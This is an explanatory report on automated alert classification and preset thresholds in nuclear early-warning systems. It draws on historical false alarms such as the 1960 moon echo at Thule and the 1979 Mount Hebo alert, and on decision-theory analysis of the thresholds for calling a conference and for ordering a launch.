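# Automated alert classification and preset thresholds in nuclear early warning, and the risk of escalation by machine

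## What is a nuclear early-warning alert, and which steps can a machine take?

A nuclear early-warning system is a network of satellites, radars, computers and command posts that detects ballistic missiles in flight and reports them before they land. An alert is a message that the system has detected a possible missile attack. The United States and the Soviet Union built large early-warning systems during the Cold War. Russia inherited the Soviet one, and China now has its own. An alert travels up a chain of military officers that can end with a head of state, who may have only minutes to decide whether to fire nuclear weapons in return.

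Computers classify detected events, sorting them into categories such as satellite, test launch or threat. They do this using thresholds, which are values or conditions set in advance that move an event to the next category or start the next step. Escalation is automatic when an alert goes to a higher level, or sets off an action, without a fresh human judgement at that point. These steps take place within nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the larger apparatus that warns of attack and carries orders to the forces. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 separate American systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

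### Why governments want the warning

Missile silos, bomber bases and command posts sit at known locations, and an attacker can destroy many of them quickly. According to the Congressional Research Service, an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine closer to shore might take half that. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a Naval Postgraduate School thesis that modelled the American warning chain step by step, allows 25 to 30 minutes for an ICBM and 9 to 12 minutes for a submarine-launched missile.

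With a few minutes' notice, bomber crews can take off, aides can move the president, and command aircraft can leave the ground. These protective actions help forces or commanders survive, and people can reverse them. Bombers can fly to holding positions and wait for orders, but a launched missile cannot be recalled. Detection, assessment, briefing and the launch procedure all take up part of an incoming missile's flight time, so analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information and choose.

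### Two kinds of sensor

Satellites are usually the first sensors to register a launch. American infrared satellites detect the heat of a large rocket's exhaust almost at once and send the data to ground stations. According to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), the data then goes immediately to three places: the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada; US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. Marsh put the main boost phase, when the rocket engines are burning, at several hundred seconds. After that, the warheads coast through space and infrared sensors have much less to detect.

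Radars bounce radio waves off the object itself, track its path and calculate where it will land. The United States has five such radar sites, in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts. Their range is about 3,000 miles, so by Knight-Boyle's account they can detect an ICBM roughly ten minutes after launch, depending on where it was launched.

Infrared sensors detect heat and radars detect radio echoes, so they tend to make different mistakes. Sunlight reflecting off a cloud may look like a rocket plume to an infrared sensor, but it produces no radar echo on a path towards North America. Requiring both kinds of sensor to detect the same launch is called dual phenomenology, and it is the main technical safeguard against acting on a natural phenomenon or a faulty sensor.

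Natalie Montoya and Scott Kemp point out in War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* that two sensors can agree that a missile is coming without showing whether it carries a nuclear weapon or whether the weapon is armed. Richter and Tom (2026) judge in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* that China's warning posture probably lacks the safeguard of requiring two sensors to agree.

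Sources also disagree about when the United States requires a second sensor to confirm a threat. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, a primer from the Institute for Security and Technology, write that the United States triggers an alert only after at least two independent sensor systems have detected the threat. In Marsh's model, the second detection comes 3 to 7 minutes after the computers have evaluated the first, and officers can already be conferring by then. In Knight-Boyle's recent account, which fits Marsh's model better, warning teams give their commanders an initial assessment shortly after the satellites detect a launch, and radar data may arrive only after the president is involved. Most likely, one sensor is enough to start the process, and the second determines how much confidence the warning commander expresses. "Alert" therefore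 includes the first message, even if no second sensor has confirmed it.

### Launch on warning, and the alternative

Launch on warning means firing missiles on sensor evidence before the attacker's weapons land. The National Security Archive, a nongovernmental publisher of declassified records, explains that if American missiles leave in time, the incoming ones strike empty silos. The alternative is to wait for confirmed detonations and retaliate with whatever survives. Waiting gives a president more time and makes retaliation against a false alarm less likely, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, though any detonation on American soil would be a catastrophe.

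Montoya and Kemp simulated Russian attacks on the 400 American silo-based missiles and found that roughly 100 to 200 would survive if the United States waited to launch, even if no Russian missile malfunctioned. The country would also have about 1,000 warheads on submarines. They add that launching early would not reduce the number of detonations on American soil. Adam Lowther and Derek Williams replied in *Why America Has a Launch on Attack Option*, published in War on the Rocks, that the main purpose is deterrence. They argue that Russian planners have less reason to attack the silos if they can't be sure the missiles will still be inside. If the planners knew the missiles would stay put, they could attack in waves, checking by satellite after each one and striking the survivors again. Lowther and Williams also doubt that submarines in port and bombers on the ground would survive.

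The dispute matters here mainly because it determines which decisions depend on an alert. A state committed to waiting would still want warning so that it could save its bombers and leaders, but it would not need to decide whether to retaliate while the evidence was still coming in.

Sources use "launch on warning" and "launch under attack" inconsistently. Marsh used the first for a launch on a single, low-confidence detection, and the second for one that requires two families of sensors and high confidence. She also reviewed authors who equated the two, and one who defined launch on warning as needing no computers or radar, only officers with emergency authority to fire. The Canadian Pugwash Group distinguishes the terms. Lowther and Williams call them interchangeable, while Montoya and Kemp think "launch on warning" is the more honest name for what Washington calls launch under attack.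 From here on, this report uses "launch on warning" for any launch on sensor evidence before impact, whether the evidence comes from one sensor or several. It uses "launch under attack" only where a source does, and states the two-sensor condition if the source intends it.

### Seven steps from signal to launch

Talk of "automating nuclear weapons" conflates tasks that different people and machines do at different times. The table splits the process into seven steps and shows what it would mean to remove human judgement entirely from each. The middle column gives American practice.

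| Step | Who or what does it now | What full automation would mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detect | Sensors and software pick out a possible launch; operators watch the output | The system reports an event that no operator has examined |
| Classify | Software calculates the path and likely impact point; people check the result | A fixed rule or trained model decides that the event is a threat, and its answer stands |
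| Pass upward | Computers transmit data; officers confer and bring in their seniors | An event that meets a threshold goes to the next level, and in the end to the president, without an officer's consent |
| Start protective actions | Commanders get aircraft airborne; aides move the president | The alert level itself sends the aircraft up |
| Advise the leader | The warning commander states a level of confidence; other commanders explain the options | Software estimates the chance of a real attack and recommends a response, with no adviser's judgement in between |
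| Order the launch | The president alone | A computer issues the order once certain conditions hold |
| Carry it out | The Pentagon command center encodes the order; crews authenticate it and turn keys | The order goes straight to the missiles |

The first two steps and part of the third already depend heavily on machines. Saltini and colleagues list algorithms that combine raw sensor feeds and characterise threats, software that sets out options for leaders under time pressure, and systems that compose an authenticated launch message after a human has made the decision. They write that none of these makes a launch decision by itself. Marsh similarly wrote in 1985 that the warning computers only reported and evaluated data, while a completely different computer system controlled the launch procedure. She was arguing against Bereanu's earlier mathematical model, which joined the American and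 Soviet warning and launch systems in one loop, so that a false alarm on one side would set off both arsenals. If the systems are separate, a faulty warning computer cannot launch weapons, though it can badly mislead the people who rely on it.

People carry out the final steps of a launch, but these steps can take only minutes. Knight-Boyle reports that the command center could transmit a launch order within about a minute and that ICBMs could fire as little as two minutes after the crews receive it. Five two-person crews control each squadron of 50 missiles, and the votes of two crews are enough to launch. This design makes it hard for a few reluctant officers to block a valid order, but it offers little protection when a valid order is based on a false alarm.

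The third and fourth steps are the hardest to establish from public records. The plainest public statement comes from a primer by Saltini and colleagues, who write that initial alerts are "automatically classified and escalated based on preset thresholds and decision protocols". But they worked from open sources and, by their own account, drew inferences where the records are secret. A more detailed document, a 2011 Strategic Command instruction, complicates their account. Hayes (2026) examines it in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, after his institute obtained it, with redactions, under the Freedom of Information Act. In the regional system that warns troops of shorter-range missiles, an operator had to take two separate actions, such as pressing the release button twice, before a missile report went out. In a crisis the site commander could reduce this to one. So at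 least in that system and at that date, a person had to act after an event was classified and before the report was sent.

Pressing a button twice prevents an accidental press, but it is not the same as weighing the evidence. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, observes that the short time available forces the procedures for assessing information and making decisions to be "almost automatic". That can be true even when people carry out every step. An officer who must forward any event that meets a written criterion adds no judgement, so the escalation is in effect automatic. Conversely, a computer can do nearly all of the calculation and still leave the judgement to a person who has the time, information and authority to stop the alert.

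### False alarms and missed attacks

A warning system can err by reporting an attack when there is none (a false alarm) or by failing to report a real one (a missed attack). Statisticians call such errors Type I and Type II, but authors in this field disagree on which is which (Marsh's Type I is the missed attack), so the plain names are less likely to confuse.

Counts of false alarms depend on the definition used. Marsh used NORAD's definition, which required a display of missiles heading for defended territory, and recorded none after 1980. Sennott and Crissey counted every conference that officers called to evaluate a possible threat, which gives 255 for 1983 alone.

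Lowering the alert threshold catches more faint launches but also causes more false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, because real launches and background noise can look alike to a sensor. Aurora, solar glare and interference can all resemble a missile, and a weak or partly hidden launch can resemble noise. According to the 2011 instruction that Hayes analysed, the relationship between doing the job and issuing anomalous reports is adjustable, but the potential for such reports "can never be eliminated".

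The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on who is being warned. Troops within range of short-range missiles have very little time to take cover, and a needless dash to a shelter does them little harm, so the regional system openly accepts more false reports in order to warn them faster, according to Hayes. Warnings of an attack on the United States itself must meet a stricter standard because the response to an error could be a nuclear war. Soviet designers eased the problem by requiring less of their system, which Podvig found had to detect a large attack that threatened the country's ability to retaliate, but not isolated launches.

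Marsh concluded that no policy can make false alarms less likely without making missed attacks more likely, or the reverse. This holds for a given set of sensors and a given amount of time, but better sensors or waiting for more data can reduce both errors. Dual phenomenology, which requires detection by both satellites and radar, sharply reduces false alarms, but the second detection takes minutes, which may be too long if the missile was launched from a submarine. The requirement also creates a new way to miss an attack. Montoya and Kemp note that if an enemy first blinds the satellites, the two-sensor condition can never be met, and it is unclear whether the United States would then hold its fire or act on radar alone.

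## How does a sensor reading become a classified alert?

Suppose an ICBM rises from a silo in central Russia. Once it has climbed above any cloud, its exhaust appears to an American infrared satellite as a bright point. Each detector in the satellite's telescope views a small patch of the Earth, and software compares the signal from that patch with a preset intensity threshold. The software treats anything weaker as background and doesn't process it further. The thresholds are secret, and they can't be the same everywhere, because sunlit cloud is much brighter than the ocean at night.

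A single bright point could be a fire, a reflection or a faulty detector, so the system next checks whether it reappears and moves. The satellites of the Defense Support Program, which the United States began launching in 1970, spun about six times a minute, sweeping their telescopes across the same spot every ten seconds. Software joins the points from successive sweeps into a track if their positions fit a single rising object. A forest fire reappears in each sweep but does not move. A glint of sunlight rarely behaves like a rocket, although sunlight passed a Soviet satellite system's tests in 1983.

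Software then compares the track with stored profiles of known missiles. The exhaust dims when a spent stage falls away and brightens when the next one ignites. The timing of these changes differs by missile type, so a good match suggests the type and therefore its maximum range. The track also shows the launch point and heading. According to the National Security Archive, the Defense Support Program could distinguish tests from a real attack by the number of launches and their trajectories. A single launch from a test site toward its usual target area is routine, but it would be very hard to explain dozens of missiles heading north from silo fields as a test.

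By this stage, people at the ground station are also looking at the event. In the 2011 regional warning procedure, an operator had to release the report by hand at this point.

### Why the predicted impact area begins as a fan

After a missile's engines stop, its warhead coasts under gravity, and the warhead's position, speed and direction at that moment determine where it will land. While the engines are still burning, software can only calculate where the warhead would land if they stopped now, in ten seconds, or at the end of a full burn.

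A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Ignore the air and the Earth's rotation, and assume that the missile flies at the most efficient angle. The arc it covers, φ, measured as an angle at the Earth's centre, then follows from its final speed v:

sin(φ/2) = Q / (2 − Q), where Q = v² / gR

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the Earth's radius. A missile whose engines stop at 5 kilometres per second travels about 3,200 kilometres. At 6 kilometres per second it travels about 5,300, and at 7.2 about 10,000. So a missile that has just passed 5 kilometres per second and is still accelerating could land anywhere along a stretch of thousands of kilometres. Its heading is also uncertain, and an error of one degree moves the estimated impact point sideways by about 110 kilometres at a range of 10,000. Together, the two uncertainties form a wedge on the map, which is the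 "fan".

The fan of possible impact points shrinks sharply when the engines stop, because the missile can't gain any more speed. The remaining uncertainty comes from measurement error and is still considerable. At a range of 10,000 kilometres, misjudging the speed by one per cent shifts the impact point by more than 400 kilometres. More measurements reduce the uncertainty further.

On the night of 14 March 1980, American sensors detected Soviet missile launches from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The launches were not unusual, but the fan of predicted impact points for one missile took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. Odom (1980) reported to the White House in *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* that officers at NORAD and the Pentagon command center convened a Threat Assessment Conference, the middle of three levels of emergency conference call. Five minutes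 later, the predicted impacts were in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

The missile had done nothing unusual in those five minutes. The preset condition in such a case is whether the predicted impact area overlaps North America, and a wide area covers much more territory than a narrow one. The test is therefore most likely to give a false positive in the first minutes, when officers most want to know whether to wake their superiors. Waiting for the area to narrow would avoid many of these errors but leave less warning time.

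### What radar and the satellite catalogue add

The clearest public description of how a radar warning system classified sensor readings is in Ray's *History of BMEWS, 1957-1964*, a declassified study for the Air Defense Command. It covers the first such system, the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System (BMEWS), which the United States built in the late 1950s and early 1960s at Thule in Greenland, Clear in Alaska and Fylingdales in England.

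Thule's four search radars had fixed reflectors, each 165 feet high and 400 feet wide. Each radar projected two flat beams, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and the other 7 degrees above it. A rising missile would cross the lower beam and then the upper one, giving the computer two positions and the time between them, from which it could approximate a trajectory. A separate tracking radar would then follow the object to weed out false alarms and refine the impact area. The planners expected to forecast the point of impact to within a radius of 300 miles, at least 15 minutes before the missile arrived.

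The results went to NORAD's operations center in Colorado Springs by two independent routes. Displays there showed the calculated launch and impact areas, the minutes left until the next impact, a five-minute summary index of the threat, signs of jamming, the condition of each radar site and the current alarm level. Ray writes that the center ordinarily received, processed and displayed all this automatically, with a manual method as backup. On that description, the first people who had to judge whether an attack was under way were at headquarters, working from a computer's summary of the radar data.

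Requiring an object to cross both beams was a classification rule, but it soon proved imperfect. Vehicles driving near the reflectors and test equipment inside the buildings produced spurious reports, but only in one beam, and NORAD's staff did not overreact. Engineers fitted the vehicles with suppression kits and confined the test equipment to screened rooms. Satellites and their fragments were a harder problem because they did cross both beams, and they set off alarms at Thule and Clear until engineers installed a modification in July 1961.

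Ray does not explain how the modification worked, but the general solution is a catalogue of known objects in space. NORAD's historical summary for the first half of 1961 describes a new center in Colorado Springs that collected observations of satellites and other space objects, calculated their orbits and issued bulletins on where each sensor should look for them. With such a catalogue, software can compare a new track with the predicted position of every known object. If one matches within a set margin, the software classifies the event as a satellite and the alert goes no further. If none matches, the object may be a missile or a satellite whose catalogue entry is out of date.

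The margins used for missiles and satellites are not public, but those for an older system, the Distant Early Warning (DEW) Line, are. The line was a chain of radar stations across Arctic Alaska and Canada, built to detect Soviet bombers. Pilots who intended to cross it filed flight plans, and the stations compared each radar track with those plans. According to the Air Defense Command's *A History of the DEW Line, 1946-1964*, an aircraft counted as friendly if it was within one hour and 100 miles of its estimated time and position and met other conditions, such as reporting its position by radio. If a track remained unidentified, the stations passed it to the commands further south.

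### The 1958 test of automatic alarms

The DEW Line needed an automatic alarm because its designers could not staff remote Arctic stations with thousands of operators. The U.S. Space Force's *North America's Polar Shield* says that the radar had to detect and verify incoming attacks on its own, with a crew of no more than ten. Lights and sounds would alert the crew to an aircraft, so nobody had to watch a screen around the clock.

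Between 1 May and 2 September 1958, the Air Force tested a stretch of 13 stations in northern Canada. Twelve aircraft, B-52 bombers and KC-97 tankers, flew through it 73 times at 2,000 to 45,000 feet. The main search radar, the FPS-19, detected every flight. The stations sent reports on 72 of them south, and 71 of those reports reached the American and Canadian operations centers properly.

The alarm attached to the same radar performed far worse. It went off about 9,750 times, and the evaluators judged only 14 per cent of the alarms to be genuine. That makes roughly 1,400 genuine alarms and 8,400 false ones, an average of nearly 70 false alarms a day over the test. The evaluators suspected that clouds, ice floes and electronic interference caused the false alarms. There were more genuine alarms than test flights, probably because as many as four radars could pick up the same aircraft and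 because ordinary traffic also crossed the line.

The radar detected every real aircraft, yet six out of seven of its alarms were not caused by aircraft. When real targets are rare and background echoes are plentiful, even a sensitive radar with a fairly selective alarm will produce mostly false alarms. Real missile attacks are much rarer than aircraft over the Arctic, which is one reason later systems put several tests between a detection and an alert.

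The second type of radar on the line, the FPS-23, was meant to catch low-flying aircraft, but it detected only 79 per cent of 49 known penetrations. At times it also gave four false alarms a minute. The Air Defense Command's historian records that operators lost confidence in it and tended to ignore its warnings, so a real target could get through even after the radar had detected it.

The remedy for the FPS-19 was to stop relying on the alarm. At the Air Defense Command's request, the contractor that ran the stations began watching the screens around the clock in January 1959, work the alarm had been meant to make unnecessary. Nobody found a remedy for the FPS-23. In November 1962 the command told the Air Force that the radar had "demonstrated virtually no operational usefulness", and the following July the Air Force closed the 28 stations that depended on it.

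### The moon over Thule, 1960

Most of the DEW Line's false alarms came from clutter. In two later cases, radars recorded echoes that appear to have come from real objects, but the system misclassified them. In the computer faults of 1979 and 1980, by contrast, false data entered the system downstream of the sensors.

On 5 October 1960, less than a week after the Thule radar began initial operations, the moon rose into its beams. In the best-known version of the story, NORAD received signals of a massive Soviet attack "with a certainty of 99.9 percent" (Wright 2015, *The Moon and Nuclear War*, Union of Concerned Scientists). Wright adds that accounts of the reaction differ, with some describing a calm check of the system and others a sense of panic. *That Time the Moon Nearly Started WWIII*, a popular retelling by Today I Found Out, describes an alert of nearly 1,000 incoming missiles and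 explains its designation, Level 5, as near-certainty of a missile contact.

The official histories confirm part of this. Ray writes that the moon triggered "alarm level five", the highest at the time, at the NORAD operations center. The moon appeared first in the lower beam and, after 20 minutes, in the upper one. But the computer predicted no impacts, so NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false. The Institute for Defense Analyses wrote a history for the Pentagon, *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975). It also reports that no impact points were predicted, and adds that the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, treated the alarm as false too.

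Neither account mentions a percentage. They also don't define the alarm levels, so we can't tell exactly what level five meant or which condition the moon had met. My guess is that "99.9 percent" began as someone's interpretation of the highest level and was later treated as a computer reading.

The official version deserves more weight, but not complete trust. Ray cites the contractor's final report on BMEWS and the command's half-yearly histories from the time, but he was writing for the organisation that ran the system, which had a reason to describe the episode as calm. Wainstein and colleagues relied partly on official service histories, so their account may not be fully independent confirmation.

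Thule had no tracking radar when it detected echoes from the moon, and according to NORAD's 1961 summary, its fully automatic operation began only on 31 January 1961, almost four months later. When the Alaskan site was at the same initial stage, staff sent its warnings by voice or teletype, and others entered them into the display by hand. If Thule worked the same way, people handled the data from the moon's echoes at several points before anything reached the generals. The display also showed the alarm level separately from the predicted impact areas, so it could show a maximum alarm with no predicted impacts. The missing impacts gave the officers a specific reason to doubt the alarm.

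A radar with a range of 2,500 nautical miles could register the moon as a nearby object, probably by matching the moon's echo to the wrong pulse. Radar measures distance by timing an echo. A pulse takes about 31 thousandths of a second to travel 2,500 nautical miles and back, but about 2.6 seconds to reach the moon and return. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses. If the receiver pairs the late echo with a recent pulse, the calculated distance is a few thousand kilometres, in the region where a missile would be. Today I Found Out gives a computed distance of 3,500 kilometres, which is consistent with this explanation.

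The engineers responded with gating, which lets a signal through only if it meets set conditions. Wainstein and colleagues describe it as a way of filtering interference or aurora out of a radar display. According to Ray, the permanent fix stopped moon echoes from entering the computer. This was in effect another preset rule, applied before the others. The Air Force's original requirement of November 1957 asked for a system that would reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena, so its planners had thought about natural objects, but the moon was not among their examples. A gate that excludes too much can also cause a missed attack, and nobody downstream will know there was anything to examine.

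### Mount Hebo, 1979

At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon command center called Colonel William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A warning system had detected a missile launched from a submarine off the Oregon coast. Odom told Brzezinski that the experience made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", according to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

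The detection came from a radar at Mount Hebo, Oregon. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* reports that the radar registered an incoming space object as a submarine-launched missile, which led to a Threat Assessment Conference.

Two days after the call, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, told Brzezinski that the cause was still undetermined. (SLBM stands for submarine-launched ballistic missile.) Investigators had found no sign of a malfunction. A Soviet object falling out of orbit could have been responsible, but further investigation had made that look less probable. The software was also supposed to distinguish such objects from missiles, which it failed to do if the later explanation is right.

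A falling satellite is a hard case for all the tests described so far. It is a solid object moving at several kilometres per second on a path that ends on the Earth's surface, so a predicted impact does not distinguish it from a missile. The catalogue is also least reliable for these objects, because drag from the upper atmosphere changes their orbits quickly in the last hours and the predicted positions go out of date. A radar that tracks the object only briefly records a small part of its path, and extending that part backwards may lead to a point in the ocean where a submarine could be.

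There was also less time to catch the mistake than at Thule. A missile from a submarine near the coast might arrive within about ten minutes, and Odom believed he had half that time left when he hung up.

### The American system in 2026

The Space Based Infrared System has taken over most of the work of the old spinning satellites. The United States launched its six main satellites between 2011 and 2022 into orbits that keep them above fixed points on the equator, and it has put more sensors on other satellites whose orbits give a better view of the far north. Each of the six carries one infrared sensor that scans the whole visible face of the Earth and another that can keep watching a chosen region. These sensors observe the same area more often than the old ones did, so software needs less time to build a track. They are also more sensitive, which lets them detect dimmer and shorter burns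 but also means the software has to filter out more events that are not missiles.

The satellites send their data to ground stations, mainly at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where software combines their views. The software can fix a plume's position in three dimensions if two satellites see it from different angles, but with only one satellite it must infer the height partly from the stored missile profile. The Space Force has been developing replacement ground software and a new generation of satellites.

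The five current radar sites steer their beams electronically and can search and track at the same time, so an object no longer has to rise through two fixed beams before the computer can estimate its path. Since 2023 the Pentagon has also been launching satellites into low orbit, starting with prototypes, to track missiles after the bright boost phase. Until now, radars have mostly done this. If the satellites work as intended, they could narrow the predicted impact area before a missile comes within radar range.

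Official descriptions of these systems cover the sensors at length but give very little detail about the decision rules. They describe software that detects and tracks objects and calculates launch and impact points, broadly as at Thule in 1961. They omit the intensity thresholds, the margins for a catalogue match, the size of fan that counts as a threat to North America, and how far trained models have replaced fixed rules in the sorting.

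The public record only partly shows where a human checks the data. For an attack on the United States itself, an operator at the ground station may well reject a bad track before the data reaches the warning teams. Regional missile reports had to wait for that operator in 2011, but the public record does not establish that data on an attack on the United States must also wait.

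## Where should an alert threshold be set?

The theory for choosing an alert threshold is public, although the real thresholds are secret. In a simple model, software gives each event a single score for how closely it resembles an attack. Harmless events mostly score low and attacks mostly score high, but scores vary enough within each group that the two distributions overlap. Designers choose a threshold, and the system raises an alert for any score above it.

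In an invented example, sensor readings average 0 for harmless events and 4 for attacks, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 2 produces false alarms on 2.3 per cent of harmless events and misses 2.3 per cent of attacks. A cut-off of 3 reduces false alarms to 0.13 per cent but misses 16 per cent of attacks, and a cut-off of 1 reverses those two rates. A better sensor moves the curves further apart. If attacks averaged 6, a cut-off of 3 would hold both error rates to 0.13 per cent.

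This is the basic idea of signal detection theory, which psychologists applied early on to radar operators in the Second World War. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the theory lets researchers measure accuracy, which is how well a detector separates the two groups, independently of bias, which is where it puts the cut-off. The theory applies equally well to a person, a machine, or the two together.

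### The decision rule

The best cut-off depends on how common attacks are and how much each kind of mistake costs. The rule is to act when

L > (probability of no attack / probability of attack) × (cost of acting wrongly / cost of failing to act in a real attack)

L, the likelihood ratio, is how many times more probable the data are in an attack than without one. In the invented example, a score of 2 is equally probable either way, so L is 1. A score of 3 is about 55 times more probable in an attack, so L is about 55.

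The rule comes from choosing the option with the lower expected harm. For acting, that is the harm of responding to a false alarm, multiplied by the probability, given the data, that there is no attack. For holding back, it is the harm of not responding to a real attack, multiplied by the probability that there is one. The rule is therefore to act once the odds of an attack, given the data, exceed the ratio of the first harm to the second. By Bayes' theorem, those odds equal the odds before the data multiplied by L.

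The harm attributed to failing to act should include only the harm that acting would have prevented, which may be much less than the total harm of the attack. For example, a launch on warning saves the missiles but does not stop the incoming warheads.

Standley, Nuño and Sharpe, in *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria*, apply the likelihood-ratio rule to attack warning but measure the harm of inaction as the expected deaths from the war. This overstates the case for launching. Even so, they conclude that no achievable false-alarm rate could justify launch on warning if the retaliation could be of any size. They make an exception if the scale of the attack is known. If satellites confirm that only ten missiles are coming, and each can kill at most a million people, they find that a likelihood ratio of about 6 justifies a launch. A ratio of 6 is very weak evidence for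 starting a nuclear war, and the exception depends on counting deaths that a launch would not prevent.

### Why a conference and a launch need different thresholds

An unnecessary conference takes a few minutes of some officers' time, but if they fail to call one during an attack, the country could lose its bombers and its leaders. If, for illustration, the missed conference is a million times worse, then officers should confer whenever the chance of a real attack exceeds one in a million.

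For a missile launch, by contrast, acting by mistake is worse than holding fire in a real attack, since the submarines can still retaliate later. If it is a thousand times worse, a launch requires about 99.9 per cent confidence. With these figures, the evidence must be a billion times stronger to justify a launch than to justify a conference.

Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, reached the same conclusion and proposed a tolerable false-warning rate for each level of response. A low-level message would alert the forces, an intermediate one would scramble the bombers, and only the highest could trigger a launch. He thought two false warnings a year would be acceptable at the lowest level.

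The threshold for scrambling bombers is harder to set. The crews can turn back, so a mistake does little direct harm. But Standley and colleagues note that launching bombers on a false alarm could force the other side to decide whether to launch on warning. A protective action that a country can reverse may still provoke an irreversible response.

### What one alert proves, and what two prove

This invented example shows how far an alert can mislead. A warning sensor produces one serious false alarm a year and detects 99 per cent of real attacks. Leaders expect attacks at a rate of 0.001 a year in calm times and 0.1 a year in a crisis. A second sensor also detects 99 per cent of attacks. It wrongly confirms one in 1,000 of the first sensor's false alarms if the two sensors' errors are unrelated, but one in 10 if they share a fault.

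| Chance that the attack is real | After one alert | After two, with 1 false agreement in 1,000 | After two, with 1 false agreement in 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calm | about 0.1% | about 50% | about 1% |
| Crisis | about 9% | about 99% | about 50% |

The calm row can be checked by counting events over 100,000 calm years, which would contain 100,000 false alarms and 100 attacks. The first sensor detects 99 of the attacks, so about one alert in a thousand is real. The second sensor confirms 98 of those attacks and, if its errors are unrelated to the first sensor's, 100 of the false alarms, so a confirmed alert is about as likely to be real as false. With the shared fault, it confirms 10,000 false alarms, and about 1 per cent of confirmed alerts are real.

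A sensor with one false alarm a year is right almost all the time, because there is almost never an attack and it almost never reports one. Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues warn in *Prove It Before You Use It* (2023) that a long run of correct "no attack" results can convince operators that a system is more accurate than it is. The table concerns the rare occasions when the system reports an attack, and its record on quiet days is little help in judging whether those reports are correct.

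All six figures easily justify a conference, but none reaches the 99.9 per cent that the invented costs require for a launch.

The shared fault does harm mainly by lowering the likelihood ratio. An alert from an independent second sensor multiplies the odds of an attack by 990, but with the shared fault it multiplies them by only 9.9, even though both sensors detect missiles as well as before. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that in dual phenomenology, two apparently independent confirmations may still share a systematic error unless analysts fully understand the sources of uncertainty.

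Two sensors that use different physics can still contribute to the same false alarm. They may send their data through the same faulty computer, or they may both correctly detect a rocket carrying a scientific experiment, and the rocket is then mistaken for an attack.

### Counting launches and combining systems

Turner worked through a hypothetical example that shows how sensitive a threshold can be. The system had to detect an attack of 20 missiles launched within five minutes. If it had a 70 per cent chance of detecting each launch, it could issue a warning after 11 detections in five minutes and still catch at least 95 per cent of such attacks.

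He then added false detections arriving at random. At 10 an hour, 11 of them would fall within the same five minutes about once in 600 years. This would happen about three times every two years at 20 an hour, and 3,000 times a year at 50 an hour. A threshold that looks very safe in one environment can therefore fail completely when false detections become a few times more frequent.

False detections that arrive in groups do similar harm. Several sensors may register the same natural event, and software should merge their reports into one. Turner calculated that about 20.6 separate false detections an hour would cause two false warnings a year. If the software failed to merge reports and the same number of detections arrived in pairs, they would cause 149 false warnings a year, and in groups of three they would cause more than 1,000. Poor merging could also make harmless launches look like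 an attack. In his examples, the chance that five such launches would set off the 11-detection alarm ranged from 6 to 69 per cent.

Raising the threshold would prevent many of these errors, but an adversary could plan an attack that stays below it. Turner noted that if the system detected 99 per cent of launches, its designers could raise the threshold from 11 to 19. An attacker could then fire 18 missiles without triggering an alert. He therefore recommended the lowest threshold that kept false warnings tolerable.

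Turner also compared ways of combining three warning systems, each with two false warnings a year. If any one of them could trigger a warning, there would be six false warnings a year. If a second system had to agree, with a slightly lower threshold for confirming than for raising the alarm, there would be one every 31 years. If all three had to agree, there would be one every 24,000 years, and the arrangement would still catch more than 99 per cent of attacks. Turner preferred requiring two of the three to agree, as the best balance of detection, false warnings and speed.

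These very low rates assume that the systems fail independently. If a second system falsely confirmed one in ten of the six yearly false warnings, the two-out-of-three rule would produce a false warning about every 20 months. Turner listed dependent errors among the complications a real design would face, and he left human judgement out of the calculations.

Requiring the reports to agree also delays the decision. If the three reports arrived at random over five minutes, waiting for all of them instead of acting on the first would add about 2.4 minutes on average. Making the fastest sensor faster would not help much, because the decision would still have to wait for the slowest.

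### When waiting for more data helps

During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, worked out a rule for when to stop collecting evidence. In his sequential test, an observer multiplies the likelihood ratios of successive observations. The observer accepts the signal as real if the product rises above an upper limit, dismisses the signal if the product falls below a lower limit, and otherwise keeps watching.

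The limits depend on the errors the observer will tolerate. If α is the acceptable probability of a false alarm and β that of a missed attack, the upper limit is approximately (1 − β)/α and the lower limit β/(1 − α). With α at 0.001 and β at 0.01, the observer concludes that an attack is under way when the product reaches 990 and dismisses the possibility when it falls to about 0.01.

Greater certainty takes little extra time because each new observation multiplies the odds. Suppose that, during a real attack, each satellite sweep typically doubles the odds that the warning is correct. Raising those odds 1,000-fold takes about 10 sweeps, 10,000-fold about 13, and 100,000-fold about 17. Making the threshold ten times stricter therefore adds about 3.3 sweeps, or roughly half a minute for the old American satellites, which swept every ten seconds. If the observations are independent, this is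 a strong argument for waiting.

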